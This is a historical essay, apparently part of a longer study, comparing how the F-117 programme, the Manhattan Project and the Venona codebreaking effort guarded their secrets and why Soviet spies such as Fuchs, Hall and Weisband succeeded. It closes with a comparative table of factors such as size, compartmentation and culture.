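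The small number of people who knew explains only part of the success. If 5,000 people knew of the aircraft throughout its five secret years in service, that amounts to 25,000 person-years of knowing the secret. The chance that none of them would talk is 90 percent under Grimes's low estimate of how often people talk, and well under 1 percent under his high one. Some people did talk, and the *Washington Post* quoted unnamed defence sources in 1986. The fighter's existence leaked, as expected under the higher estimate, but its shape stayed secret.

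Isolation is a better explanation for that difference than compartments, which cannot account for it because anyone who worked on the aircraft at Tonopah could see its shape. Outsiders had little chance to photograph an aircraft that flew only at night from a desert base, and reporters had no way to check a source's spoken description. The secret also had to be kept for only a short time. Ultra's veterans had to stay silent for 29 years, mostly after they had left the work, while many F-117 staff still had jobs and clearances to lose when the Pentagon disclosed the aircraft.

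Experience in secret work probably helped too. A Lockheed engineer recalled, in an account reposted on the forum HarpGamer, that most of the Have Blue team already held "Agency" clearances, apparently from the CIA, and the Air Force chose mostly combat veterans as its first pilots. But the same Skunk Works culture led to the missing documents. The programme also had some luck against espionage. The FBI caught the best-known would-be seller of its stealth secrets in a sting, and the girlfriend of the employee with plans at home reported him.

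### Why the Pentagon disclosed it

By 1988, secrecy had become more expensive and less effective. After the crash of October 1987, an A-7 also crashed, and reporters discovered that its pilot belonged to the same unit as the man killed near Bakersfield. The A-7s were meant to provide cover for the F-117, but they now drew attention to it because the unit seemed to fly the only ones left in the active forces. Lockheed workers had also sued the company over health hazards they blamed on the F-117's materials. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the Pentagon could no longer justify the expense of hiding a programme that so many people were discussing.

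The Los Angeles Times' *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing* reported that the Reagan administration first planned a briefing for October, then shelved it after protests. Reagan had accused Brown in 1980 of giving away stealth to win votes. His own administration made its announcement two days after the presidential election.

The Pentagon released one blurry photograph. Pilots began to fly occasionally by day, but staff still could not talk about their work. In 1990, when F-117s left for the Persian Gulf, the Air Force withheld their refuelling data even from the crews who refuelled them in flight.

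## The Manhattan Project: hidden from the public and penetrated by Soviet spies

From September 1942, General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, huge plants separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. At Hanford in Washington state, reactors made plutonium, the other possible fuel. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico.

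The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in mid-1944, according to a secret postwar personnel report cited in Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Los Alamos had a couple of thousand staff at most. Turnover was high, so contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. On the Hanford construction site, a fifth of the workforce left in an average month. Groves therefore could not rely on long service or shared habits to keep people quiet, as Bletchley Park and the Skunk Works partly could.

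### Groves's security system

Groves called compartmentation "the very heart of security". He enforced the need-to-know rule by organizing employees into small teams that could not discuss or inspect one another's work, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history.

Managers also distributed plant drawings so that each person saw as little of the whole as possible, told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and split orders for raw materials among several firms. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making. Most workers on the project did not know what their own building produced.

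According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, every worker signed a pledge of silence, and censors read the mail at Los Alamos. Press censorship was voluntary. In June 1943, the federal Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had feared such a request might do more harm than good. His staff monitored about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines but let local papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some news of the sites, because complete silence would have attracted more attention.

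Some details still reached print. Late in 1943, a *Washington Post* columnist described a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state, and several Tennessee newspapers quoted a general as saying that the Oak Ridge works was making a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

By withholding their research, the scientists also gave the Soviets a clue. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* recounts how Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American research on nuclear fission had suddenly almost disappeared from print. In April 1942, he wrote to Stalin to warn him of the danger.

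Groves hid the cost within the Army's engineering budget until 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year. That February, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. Four senators received the same briefing in June. These seven legislators arranged the money without telling most other members of Congress what it was for. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan who had heard rumours of waste, refused to approve the next budget without more information, and five members toured Oak Ridge in May 1945. Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Stalin is said to have known of the project long before Truman did.

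### The dispute over compartmentation

Scientists objected to compartmentation more than to any other security rule. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that without it, scientists would have realized eighteen months earlier that the project could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The necessary facts had been known, he said, but "the two two's were in a different compartment". The figure is one participant's guess, but his colleague James Franck, who accepted that the Army had needed to be strict, also thought that secrecy had wasted talent and time. Groves believed that compartmentation made people more efficient because they had to "stick to their knitting".

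In June 1943, Groves and the directors of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed on what information the two laboratories could exchange. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded several subjects, including the plutonium production reactors. Only Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer or a designated group leader could exchange the most sensitive information, and only by visiting Chicago.

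The rules were looser inside Los Alamos. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientific staff discuss the whole problem of building a bomb, which they did at a weekly colloquium. Groves disliked the arrangement, but the laboratory's isolation made it easier to accept. The physicist Edward Condon still found the rules too restrictive and left after about a month. He wrote that the security policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

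The compromise shows that Groves valued speed most. He said after the war that it had been paramount in every decision about security, including whom to clear. Workers at Oak Ridge could run the machines without understanding the product, so he could keep them ignorant, but doing the same at Los Alamos would have delayed the bomb.

### Fifteen hundred cases of loose talk

In late 1944, Groves commissioned a classified internal history, now available online in 36 volumes as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, reports its figures on security:

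- more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorized people
- about 100 suspected espionage cases
- about 200 suspected sabotage cases
- more than 1,200 corrected violations of the rules for handling classified material.

Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. Some turned out to be harmless. In one case, agents investigated Protestant clergymen in the South who had compared the energy in uranium-235 with the power of God. The clergymen had taken the idea from a Bible college's pamphlet. Employees who broke the rules usually received a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

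These figures make Grimes's estimates of how often people talk look very low. If the project employed about 100,000 people at a time and the 1,500 cases cover two years, investigators found one case for about every 130 person-years of work, a rate about 30 times Grimes's high estimate and 1,800 times his low one. However, he was estimating disclosures that expose a whole secret, and none of these cases did. Compartmentation must have helped, since most of the people who talked had little to reveal.

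According to the history, the grounds for protecting information were "largely patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the value of surprising the enemy. This is evidence of what security officers appealed to, not proof that these motives kept people quiet. The officers had little else to appeal to, because they could not tell most workers what the secret was. The appeal also had little force with anyone who believed that helping the Soviet Union, an ally, would help win the war.

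The Army had caught some spies and assumed that it had stopped the rest. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the history on which the compilers wrongly claimed that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information".

### Six Soviet spies

The KGB (then under other names) and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, both spied on the project. Their first news of an Anglo-American bomb came from Britain in September 1941. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, who saw secret British papers on the subject. Cairncross later passed Ultra decrypts to Moscow. The KGB soon began looking for sources in America, but it got its best ones there through volunteers, relatives and luck.

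Los Alamos National Laboratory considers Klaus Fuchs by far the most damaging spy at Los Alamos. Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 while working on British atomic research. He went to New York with a group of British scientists, worked there on separating uranium, and joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos in 1944. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction begins, and he gave Moscow a detailed account of the design.

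Groves relied on British assurances that Fuchs was trustworthy. British security officers had received a German report in the 1930s that called him a Communist, but they discounted it because it came from the Nazi police. Decrypted Soviet cables later led investigators to Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950 and spent nearly ten years in prison.

The second physicist, Theodore Hall, had graduated from Harvard at 18. His professors recommended him to the project, and he did not know its purpose until he reached Los Alamos. He was also a young Communist, which the Army's investigators either missed or disregarded. On leave in New York in autumn 1944, he sought out a Soviet intelligence officer and volunteered. He told the Soviets that he did not want their country to face atomic blackmail after the war. Hall passed on information about implosion that supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs had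 supplied. The FBI learned of his spying in the early 1950s, but the government never charged him because he admitted nothing and it was unwilling to reveal in court that it had decrypted Soviet cables.

David Greenglass, an Army machinist who happened to be assigned to Los Alamos, knew much less physics, but he made parts for the models that scientists used to develop implosion. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017) describes how his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. Rosenberg already ran a network of engineers spying for the KGB, and the Army knew that he was a Communist. Because Rosenberg could not safely visit New Mexico, he and his wife, Ethel, persuaded Greenglass's wife, Ruth, to go. Greenglass agreed to spy because, as he later put it, "I was a good Communist". The Army had cleared him without discovering what his relatives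 were doing. Greenglass received 15 years in prison after testifying against the Rosenbergs, whom the government executed in 1953, while Ruth was never charged.

Historians did not identify the fourth known spy at Los Alamos until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) named him as Oscar Seborer, an engineer whom the Soviets called "Godsend". Like Greenglass, he was a technically trained soldier. He came from a family with Communist ties and worked in a group that developed the firing circuits for the implosion bomb. He gave the Soviets information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, but exactly what he passed is still unclear. An informant told the FBI about him in 1955, after Seborer had moved to the Soviet Union. He never faced trial and died in Moscow in April 2015.

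George Koval had the most elaborate past to hide. Born in America to Communist parents, he moved with them to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s, earned an engineering degree in Moscow and joined the GRU. He returned to the United States under his own name, with a false explanation for the missing years. The Army drafted him, trained him as an engineer without knowing about his Moscow degree, and sent him to Oak Ridge. The historian Robert Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, calls this posting "a lucky hit for the GRU".

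Koval checked for radiation, so he could move around sites where other employees saw only their own workplaces. A CIA (2021) review of Ann Hagedorn's biography of Koval describes him driving across Oak Ridge every day in an Army jeep. In June 1945, he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that produced polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. He reported on the work at both places. Koval returned to the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, before the FBI knew he was a spy. President Putin made him a Hero of Russia after his death.

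The Army had warnings about Clarence Hiskey. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) reports that his former professors told investigators he was "an out-and-out Red". He was also a capable chemist, and the project employed him anyway, first at Columbia University and then in Chicago. Hiskey was already working for Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living in America under a false identity. It is uncertain what he gave Adams, but according to Russian records, a source called "Kemp", almost certainly Hiskey, supplied nearly 4,000 pages of documents and samples of nuclear materials.

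Army investigators saw Hiskey meet Adams in 1944. The Army called Hiskey up from the reserve and sent him to a base near the Arctic Circle. On the way, an agent searched his luggage and found seven pages of top-secret notes on the project. The Army confiscated them quietly, because a trial would have publicized the bomb. After the war, prosecutors could not use much of their evidence because agents had obtained it through illegal searches. Hiskey also refused to answer questions. He later worked as a university teacher and industrial chemist.

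Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, also passed information to the GRU. Russell McNutt, an engineer whom Rosenberg had recruited, helped design the main uranium plant at Oak Ridge. In summer 1944, a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and walked out. Soviet officers tried to find and recruit him but never learned his name.

### Why compartmentation did not stop Fuchs or Hall

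Fuchs and Hall met the need-to-know standard because they were helping to solve the implosion problem. Fuchs would have known a great deal about the bomb from his own calculations even if Los Alamos had banned its colloquium. Groves's fears about the open discussions were reasonable, since they let both men see how their work fit into the wider design. Stricter compartments would have reduced what the two men could give away, but Fuchs would still have known the core of the design, and everyone else would have worked more slowly.

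Several partial accounts were also more useful to Moscow than one, because Soviet officers worried that a single source might exaggerate or plant false information. They could compare reports from a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist at Los Alamos, none of whom knew that the others were spying.

The KGB then broke its own rule of compartmentation. It was short of couriers, so it told Harry Gold, who collected material from Fuchs, to visit Greenglass on the same trip to New Mexico. When Fuchs confessed in 1950, his description of his courier led the FBI to Gold. Gold led it to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Rosenberg. Haynes thinks there would have been no Rosenberg case if the KGB had used a separate courier.

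### Why counterintelligence missed them

One explanation for the Soviets' success is that Groves's staff were mainly guarding the project's secrets from others. Alex Wellerstein argues in his book *Restricted Data* (2021) that they kept out Axis spies and kept Congress and the public ignorant, but failed to keep out Soviet spies. Groves worried that Congress would cut off the project's funding or investigate him after the war. He later testified that his security system had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. According to Haynes, the FBI and the Army made German espionage their first priority, followed by Japanese and Italian, with Soviet fourth.

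Security agents did catch people working for the Soviets. From February 1943, they knew that Soviet officials were getting information from the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist there, lost his place on the project after he offered his notes to a Communist organizer whose house the FBI had bugged. The Army dismissed other suspects or drafted them and gave them harmless work. Surveillance of known Communists and Soviet officials could catch people who contacted them directly, but it was much less useful against Fuchs and Greenglass, who met a courier the Army was not watching.

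German incompetence was also a major reason Germany failed to penetrate the project. The FBI turned one German agent into a double agent soon after he arrived, and it controlled the radio station that other agents used to send their reports. German physicists heard rumours of an Allied bomb but learned nothing more.

Rivalry between the FBI and Army intelligence made things worse. The Army did not tell the FBI about the project at first, and the FBI took a couple of years to work out that it existed. Haynes recounts that teams from both agencies once followed the chemist Martin Kamen to lunch with a Soviet officer and tried to go through the restaurant door at the same time. Kamen said that he and the officer had discussed only nuclear medicine, but he lost his job. However, it is hard to connect this rivalry with the failure to catch any particular spy at Los Alamos, because neither agency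 seems to have withheld a decisive clue from the other.

The most difficult problem was that many talented scientists had Communist friends or had been Communists. Oppenheimer had such friends, and his wife and brother had been party members. In June 1943, an Army counterintelligence officer reported that he might still be connected with the party. Groves cleared him the next month because he was "absolutely essential to the project". As far as anyone knows, Oppenheimer rejected every Soviet approach. A rule excluding everyone with past Communist ties would have removed the project's director as well as some spies.

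Scarce talent helps explain why the Army accepted Oppenheimer and Hiskey, but it could have replaced Greenglass, an ordinary machinist. The number of checks better explains why it accepted him and Koval. Wellerstein notes that by 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month to check names, mostly in paper files. A patient investigator might have questioned Koval's missing years in the Soviet Union, but few recruits received that much attention.

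The Department of Energy thinks nobody could have prevented Soviet penetration, given the size of the existing spy network and the number of sympathizers. That is probably true of the project as a whole but less convincing for individual spies, since Britain had a specific warning about Fuchs and the Army had several about Hiskey. The project also had trouble deterring others by punishing the spies it caught, because a public trial would have revealed the secret the project was protecting.

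### How much the spying helped

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. The design was almost identical to that of the American plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The country already had strong physicists, who had made good progress on chain reactions before the war. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union 12 to 18 months or more.

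Michael Gordin is less sure that the spies saved any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he points out that Soviet scientists suspected deception and laboriously checked the information they received. He accepts that the information reduced their uncertainty, since they could concentrate on a design they believed had worked. Nobody can test how long the Soviet project would have taken without the spies. But checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so Holloway's estimate of two or three years seems more plausible than no saving.

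The spies also saved the Soviets money. The Manhattan Project tried several ways to make bomb fuel and ran into many dead ends, some of which the Soviets could avoid. The Soviets particularly needed the plutonium design because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. With poorer ore, separating enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The theft of the design therefore weakened the American and British attempt to control the ore.

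### The Smyth Report

Truman revealed the project's existence on 6 August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. Within a week, with Groves's approval, the government published a technical account by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the science and the general methods of producing the fuel but left out the design of the bomb.

Groves had practical reasons to publish so much. Tens of thousands of people who had worked on the project could now talk about it, and journalists were asking questions. The report gave these workers a clear limit, since they could discuss only what it contained. Officials also believed that Americans had a right to know about such an important weapon, and that the Soviets would soon discover most of the published information anyway.

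Critics thought Groves had given away too much in the Smyth report. He considered the most advanced technical details to be the real secret, whereas they thought a general outline of the American work would save a rival time. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems and to introduce thousands of new engineers to the subject. Fuchs and Hall had already supplied much of what the report left out.

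## Venona: known to Moscow and unknown to the American public

Investigators identified Fuchs and Hall from old Soviet telegrams. The Army's codebreaking service at Arlington Hall, in Virginia, had been storing copies of such telegrams since 1939, but nobody had studied them. On 1 February 1943 it assigned Gene Grabeel, who had recently been a schoolteacher, to study them. According to Benson and Warner, Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence ordered the work because he worried that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler. Many of the telegrams turned out to concern espionage.

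### How reused key gave the messages away

A Soviet clerk enciphered a telegram in two steps. He first replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then added random digits, called key, from a page of his one-time pad. He added each digit separately, without carrying. Suppose two clerks had the same page, and one was sending the code number 4821 and the other 1603. If the key was 7395, the first clerk sent 1116 and the second 8998. Subtracting the second number from the first, again digit by digit, cancels the key and leaves 3228, the difference between the two code numbers. A codebreaker who guesses one code number can then work out the other and check whether it makes sense.

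Early in 1942, the KGB's printing centre made second copies of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into different pads. In autumn 1943, Lieutenant Richard Hallock found evidence of this in telegrams about trade. The analysts later discovered that spies and trade officials had often used the same key. They also had to reconstruct a codebook they had never seen. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, began this work in 1946. On 20 December that year, he read a two-year-old KGB telegram that listed leading scientists working on the atomic bomb.

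The analysts never read these messages as they were being sent, and most stayed unreadable. The NSA says the analysts could read at least part of 49 percent of the KGB's telegrams from New York to Moscow for 1944, 15 percent for 1943 and 1.8 percent for 1942. They had translated about 3,000 messages by the time the programme closed on 1 October 1980. The programme lasted until then because the FBI, the CIA and the British still hoped to identify more of the people behind the cover names.

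### Who found out, and when

| Audience | First information | Regular or official access |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow | Vague hints in 1944 | Through spies, from about 1945 to 1951 |
| British codebreakers | Before the FBI | Full-time work by 1948 |
| FBI | Late summer of 1947 | October 1948 |
| CIA | A few officers in 1948 | Officially in 1953 |
| President Truman | Unknown | No firm evidence of any |
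| American public | One remark in the press in July 1948 | July 1995 |

Clarke gave the FBI its first hint when he asked its liaison officer for a list of Soviet cover names. From October 1948, the FBI agent Robert Lamphere worked directly with Gardner. Gardner supplied translations, and Lamphere looked for people who matched the details in them.

The rules on sharing results kept changing inside Arlington Hall. Gardner recalled orders to withhold his results from the Navy, the CIA, the British and even the colleagues whose work he depended on. Benson (1995), in an internal NSA history, reports that one of the first analysts on the project was disappointed to learn years later that Gardner had been reading KGB messages. The Army had better grounds for excluding the CIA, since Soviet agents had penetrated its wartime predecessor, the Office of Strategic Services.

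Historians disagree about whether anyone told Harry Truman about Venona. He publicly dismissed the charges against Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, as a "red herring", and he wrote in his memoirs that wartime America had been almost free of espionage. Benson and Warner infer that he either never heard about Venona or did not grasp its importance, but they found no definitive evidence. Senator Moynihan, whose commission had criticized overclassification, argued in his book *Secrecy* (1998) that General Omar Bradley had decided not to tell him. Moynihan relied on a 1949 FBI memo in which Bradley took responsibility for informing the president if necessary, but the memo does not show that Bradley never did so. Truman may also have received some of the findings in FBI reports without knowing where they came from, which would have made them easier to dismiss.

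The public got one clue in July 1948, when newspapers reported that Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier, had told a grand jury about a Roosevelt aide who learned that the Americans were about to break "the Russian secret code". Almost nothing more became public for about thirty years.

### What Weisband and Philby gave away

The aide was apparently Lauchlin Currie, and his warning probably reached Soviet intelligence in spring 1944. That May, KGB clerks changed how they marked the starting point of the key in each telegram, possibly because of the warning. If so, the warning backfired, because the new method made the telegrams easier to break.

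William Weisband knew far more. He had worked for Soviet intelligence since the 1930s, first as a courier in New York and then in Los Angeles, where he collected aircraft secrets from an engineer named Jones Orin York. The two men had identified each other by matching halves of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. The Army drafted Weisband in 1942 and used him as a linguist. He arrived at Arlington Hall in late 1944 without the usual security check for intelligence work, but a colonel who knew him from the Mediterranean vouched for him.

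He was sociable, sold jewellery to colleagues and gave a party for the section chiefs and their secretaries. He was one of the best Russian speakers in the building, so he had a reason to visit almost any desk. He asked the secretary who typed the Russian section's reports to show him anything interesting. He stood behind Gardner while Gardner worked on the list of atomic scientists, and he helped run the practice exercise that trained new Venona analysts. Nobody closely checked what staff took home.

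It is harder to establish what Weisband told Moscow and when. The NSA dates his renewed contact with the KGB to early 1945. Benson and Warner think his first reports were probably sketchy, but that by 1947 he could have told Moscow that the Americans were reading KGB telegrams. The best Soviet evidence comes from notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, made in its archives in the 1990s. *William Weisband* (Gonzalez, 2020) quotes Vassiliev's extracts from a 1949 report about Weisband, under the code name "Zhora". According to the report, he revealed that the Americans had learned about Soviet forces, industry and atomic research. Outside historians cannot check the notes against the original files.

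Kim Philby's position was different, because the British government had sent him to receive this information. He had told the KGB in 1944 that British codebreakers were studying Soviet ciphers. In October 1949 he arrived in Washington as MI6's liaison officer. He met Gardner only a few times, but from April 1950 he received the translations that Arlington Hall sent to the British.

Weisband could tell Moscow how the codebreakers worked, and Philby could tell it whom they were about to identify. A KGB file suggests that by late September 1949, before he reached Washington, Philby had learned that the British and Americans suspected Fuchs. Moscow reportedly began warning Fuchs's American contacts the next month. Philby also followed the search for a source in the British embassy, whom the analysts identified as the diplomat Donald Maclean. Maclean fled in May 1951 with Guy Burgess, another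 Soviet agent, after a warning that Benson attributes to Philby.

MI6 recalled Philby the following month. In September 1951, analysts first recovered his cover name, STANLEY, from telegrams between Moscow and London.

### The telegrams that survived and the systems that went silent

The two men's betrayals could do little to protect the old telegrams, because the Army already had copies and Soviet missions had used most of the duplicate pages by the end of 1944. Moscow could warn or withdraw agents, but it could not re-encipher messages already sent. Gardner and his colleagues therefore did much of their most productive work after Weisband had seen what they were doing.

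Moscow could still change the systems it was using. Between 1946 and 1948, American and British codebreakers broke several Soviet military and internal ciphers, which provided more recent information than Venona did. During 1948, these systems disappeared one after another. In November, the head of the British codebreaking service wrote to Arlington Hall about the sudden loss.

Codebreakers called the loss "Black Friday". Many writers date it to 29 October 1948, but Benson uses the name for a change to Soviet diplomatic ciphers on 20 December 1949, a Tuesday. Venona continued after both events.

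The case against Weisband rests first on his access. He worked on or near every major Soviet system that the Americans and British broke in those years, and all of them went silent. Clarke and a senior naval codebreaker told the FBI that the Soviets had changed their domestic systems each time Arlington Hall broke one. The 1949 Soviet report is stronger evidence, because it claimed that measures based on his material had caused "a significant decrease in the effectiveness" of American codebreaking.

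But the codebreakers did not at first conclude that a spy was responsible. In October 1948, the Navy studied a Soviet order from August to send as many enciphered messages as possible by landline, where foreign radio operators could not intercept them. It found no clear sign of a leak and judged the changes to be reasonable security measures. The formal conclusion was that Soviet security staff had noticed their own weak practices, though some senior codebreakers still suspected a spy. Cecil Phillips, a Venona analyst who had known Weisband, later reviewed each lost system for Benson's history. He had little doubt that Weisband had played a part, but could not attribute any particular change to him with certainty.

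The Navy's investigators did not know about Weisband, so their conclusion deserves less weight than the Soviet report. But intelligence officers have reasons to exaggerate what their agents achieve, and the passages Gonzalez quotes do not match the measures to particular ciphers. Weisband probably caused much of the loss, but some changes might have happened without him.

Gonzalez goes further, arguing that the silence hid Soviet shipments to North Korea before the North invaded the South in June 1950, and that earlier warning might have allowed the United States to avoid the war. The codebreakers might well have noticed the shipments, but Washington might still not have understood what they meant or been able to stop the invasion.

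### The price of keeping Moscow's secret

Venona eventually exposed Weisband. Cover names in the telegrams led the FBI to one of York's later handlers, who led it to York, and in April 1950 York named Weisband. His employers suspended him the next month. Weisband denied spying and was never charged with espionage, but he served a year in prison for contempt of court after disobeying a grand jury's instructions.

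Oliver Kirby, who had been in charge of the Russian work, told Benson that the agency was glad to put the case behind it and limit the publicity. He also described what a trial might have revealed, but the NSA blacked out that passage before releasing the history. Weisband later sold insurance near Arlington Hall. In 1966 the FBI said it had no objection to the NSA asking for his cooperation, but nothing came of the idea, and he died the next year.

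By then Moscow had known about Venona for well over a decade, yet Theodore Hall remained free, partly because prosecutors would not reveal the program in court. The secrecy also distorted politics. In 1953 the attorney general publicly accused Harry Dexter White, a Treasury official who had died five years earlier, of having been a traitor. Truman disputed the claim that he had ignored FBI warnings about White, and Lamphere had to prepare the FBI's account of the affair without directly using the telegrams that named White.

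Historians argued for decades about Bentley's credibility without access to the messages in which 29 of the Americans she had accused of KGB connections appeared. While the messages were secret, accusers could exaggerate the evidence and defenders could deny that there was any. Publication has settled much of this argument, but some historians still dispute the FBI's view that the agent called ALES was Hiss.

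The Americans had good reasons to keep Venona secret, at least at first. Moscow knew that they could read some old telegrams, but after Philby's recall it no longer had his reports on which ones. In 1953 and 1954 the analysts broke an older KGB codebook, which let them read messages from 1942 and 1943 that neither of Moscow's informants could have reported on. Soviet officers had to guess which of their former agents the FBI had identified. A public trial would have revealed some of them and shown other countries how good American codebreakers were.

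Publication could also have hurt innocent people. Benson warns that being named in the telegrams does not prove that someone was a spy, because the KGB also wrote about public figures whose loyalty nobody doubted. Many identifications were tentative, and the people identified could not have challenged them in court without access to the evidence.

These arguments weakened as the agents aged and investigations ended. The NSA cited the age of the material and the difficulty of investigating further when it decided to close the programme, but it kept the translations secret for another fifteen years. Protecting individuals could justify withholding some names for that long, but hardly the existence of the whole programme.

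### A short list with a spy on it

By 1954, only 12 people worked in the inner Venona group at the NSA. Gardner and his British colleague typed their own translations, supposedly for security reasons. This kept the number of people with access very low, but a short access list had not kept out Philby, who, like Fuchs, met the need-to-know rule. Weisband was never a member of Gardner's small team, but Arlington Hall did not divide its Russian work into compartments until about the end of 1948, after he had seen most of it. The compartments may have limited what he learned afterwards, but they came too late to protect what he had already passed on.

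They also made it harder to investigate Weisband. The FBI agents on his case did not know about Venona, and nobody told Lamphere how close he had been to it. In 1960, the NSA's director of security learned from the CIA what York had told the FBI ten years earlier.

The telegrams probably mentioned Weisband. In June 1943, the KGB's New York office reported that an agent called ZVENO, Russian for "link", had spent four weeks learning Italian at a school in a Virginia town whose name ended in "-ington". He would soon leave for Britain, where a contact would greet him with the words "Hullo, Bill". Weisband was training at Arlington Hall that month and sailed for Britain in July. The NSA's best translation, issued in 1979, 12 years after Weisband's death, still listed ZVENO as unidentified. Benson, who linked ZVENO to Weisband while researching his history in the 1990s, suspects that the analysts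 still working on Venona had never heard the details of the Weisband case.

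## What the four cases show when compared, and tests on other programmes

The number of people in a project is not enough to predict whether it will keep its secret. Only 12 people worked in Venona's inner group in 1954, and by then Moscow had known about the programme for years. Ultra's headquarters employed about 10,000 people, yet Germany went on using Enigma until it surrendered.

| | Ultra | F-117 | Manhattan Project | Venona |
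|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | About 10,000 staff at Bletchley Park in 1944; far fewer saw the whole | Several thousand knew of a secret aircraft; fewer knew how well it worked | 125,310 staff at the peak, most of them ignorant of the purpose | A small team, with 12 in the inner group by 1954 |
| Years | The war, then 29 years of silence | 10, from contract to announcement | 3 | 52, including 15 after the work ended |
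| Compartmentation | Strict between huts | Strict at Lockheed; anyone working on the finished aircraft could see its shape | Strict in the plants, loose inside Los Alamos | Little until late 1948, then strict |
| Culture | Wartime loyalty | Long experience of secret work | Patriotism in the plants, open discussion among scientists | Trust among colleagues |
| Sanctions | Prison; no trial for Cairncross | Prison, loss of job and clearance | Prison; few trials, for fear of publicity | Prison; no espionage trial for Weisband |
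| Rival's recruiting appeal | Germany: slight. Soviet Union: strong | Soviet Union: mainly money, in the known cases | Germany: slight. Soviet Union: strong | Soviet Union: strong |
| Rival's attention | Germany: inquiries that cleared Enigma. Soviet Union: agents inside British intelligence | Soviet Union: close reading of the press | Germany: a few poor agents. Soviet Union: a large campaign | Soviet Union: high, because its own ciphers were at risk |
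| Result with Germany | Kept, despite a warning in 1943 | Not applicable | Kept | Not applicable |
| Result with the Soviet Union | Lost in part | Design apparently kept | Lost | Lost |
| Result with the public | Kept until 1974 | Fighter reported by 1986, shape kept until 1988 | Kept until August 1945 | Kept until 1995 |

### Which factors fit the results

Ultra and the Manhattan Project are the most useful pair to compare, because both kept their secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. Each programme had the same staff and rules against both rivals, so the different outcomes must be due to the rivals themselves or to how some of the staff felt about them.

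Size does not separate the successes from the failures. The Manhattan Project was 12 times as large as Bletchley Park and kept its secrets from Germany just as well. Size probably matters more for loose talk, which was common in both the Manhattan Project and the F-117 programme, than for espionage. A spy service needs only one or two people in the right jobs, and even a very small team may include such a person.

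Compartmentation did more to limit what a spy such as Cairncross could give away than to prevent spying. Insiders could learn far more if they needed the most sensitive material to do their jobs, as Fuchs and Philby did, or if their jobs took them all over their workplaces, as those of Weisband, a linguist, and Koval, a radiation inspector, did.

The effect of culture is harder to judge. Bletchley's veterans kept Ultra out of print for decades, whereas Groves's investigators recorded 1,500 cases of loose talk in a few years. Those investigators counted remarks that might have gone unrecorded elsewhere, so the comparison is unfair to the Manhattan Project. A habit of silence towards the public also did not stop people who had decided to help Moscow, such as Cairncross, who kept the decrypts from the press but passed them to the Soviet Union for years.

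All four programmes could threaten people with prison, so the law cannot explain why their results differed. The remaining explanations are the rival's appeal and effort. The four programmes faced six tests against a hostile or competing state, counting Germany and the Soviet Union separately. They lost the three in which the Soviet Union could draw on Communists and sympathizers of the 1930s and 1940s. If the three losses had fallen at random among the six tests, the chance of this exact pattern would have been one in twenty.

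The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the six tests were not independent. Cairncross contributed to two of the losses, and Philby, who came from the same Cambridge circle, contributed to the third. The Soviet Union also worked harder at spying than Germany did, so it is hard to tell from these cases whether a rival's appeal or its effort mattered more. There is some evidence for appeal, because Fuchs and Hall both volunteered, and Soviet officers only had to be where a sympathizer could find them.

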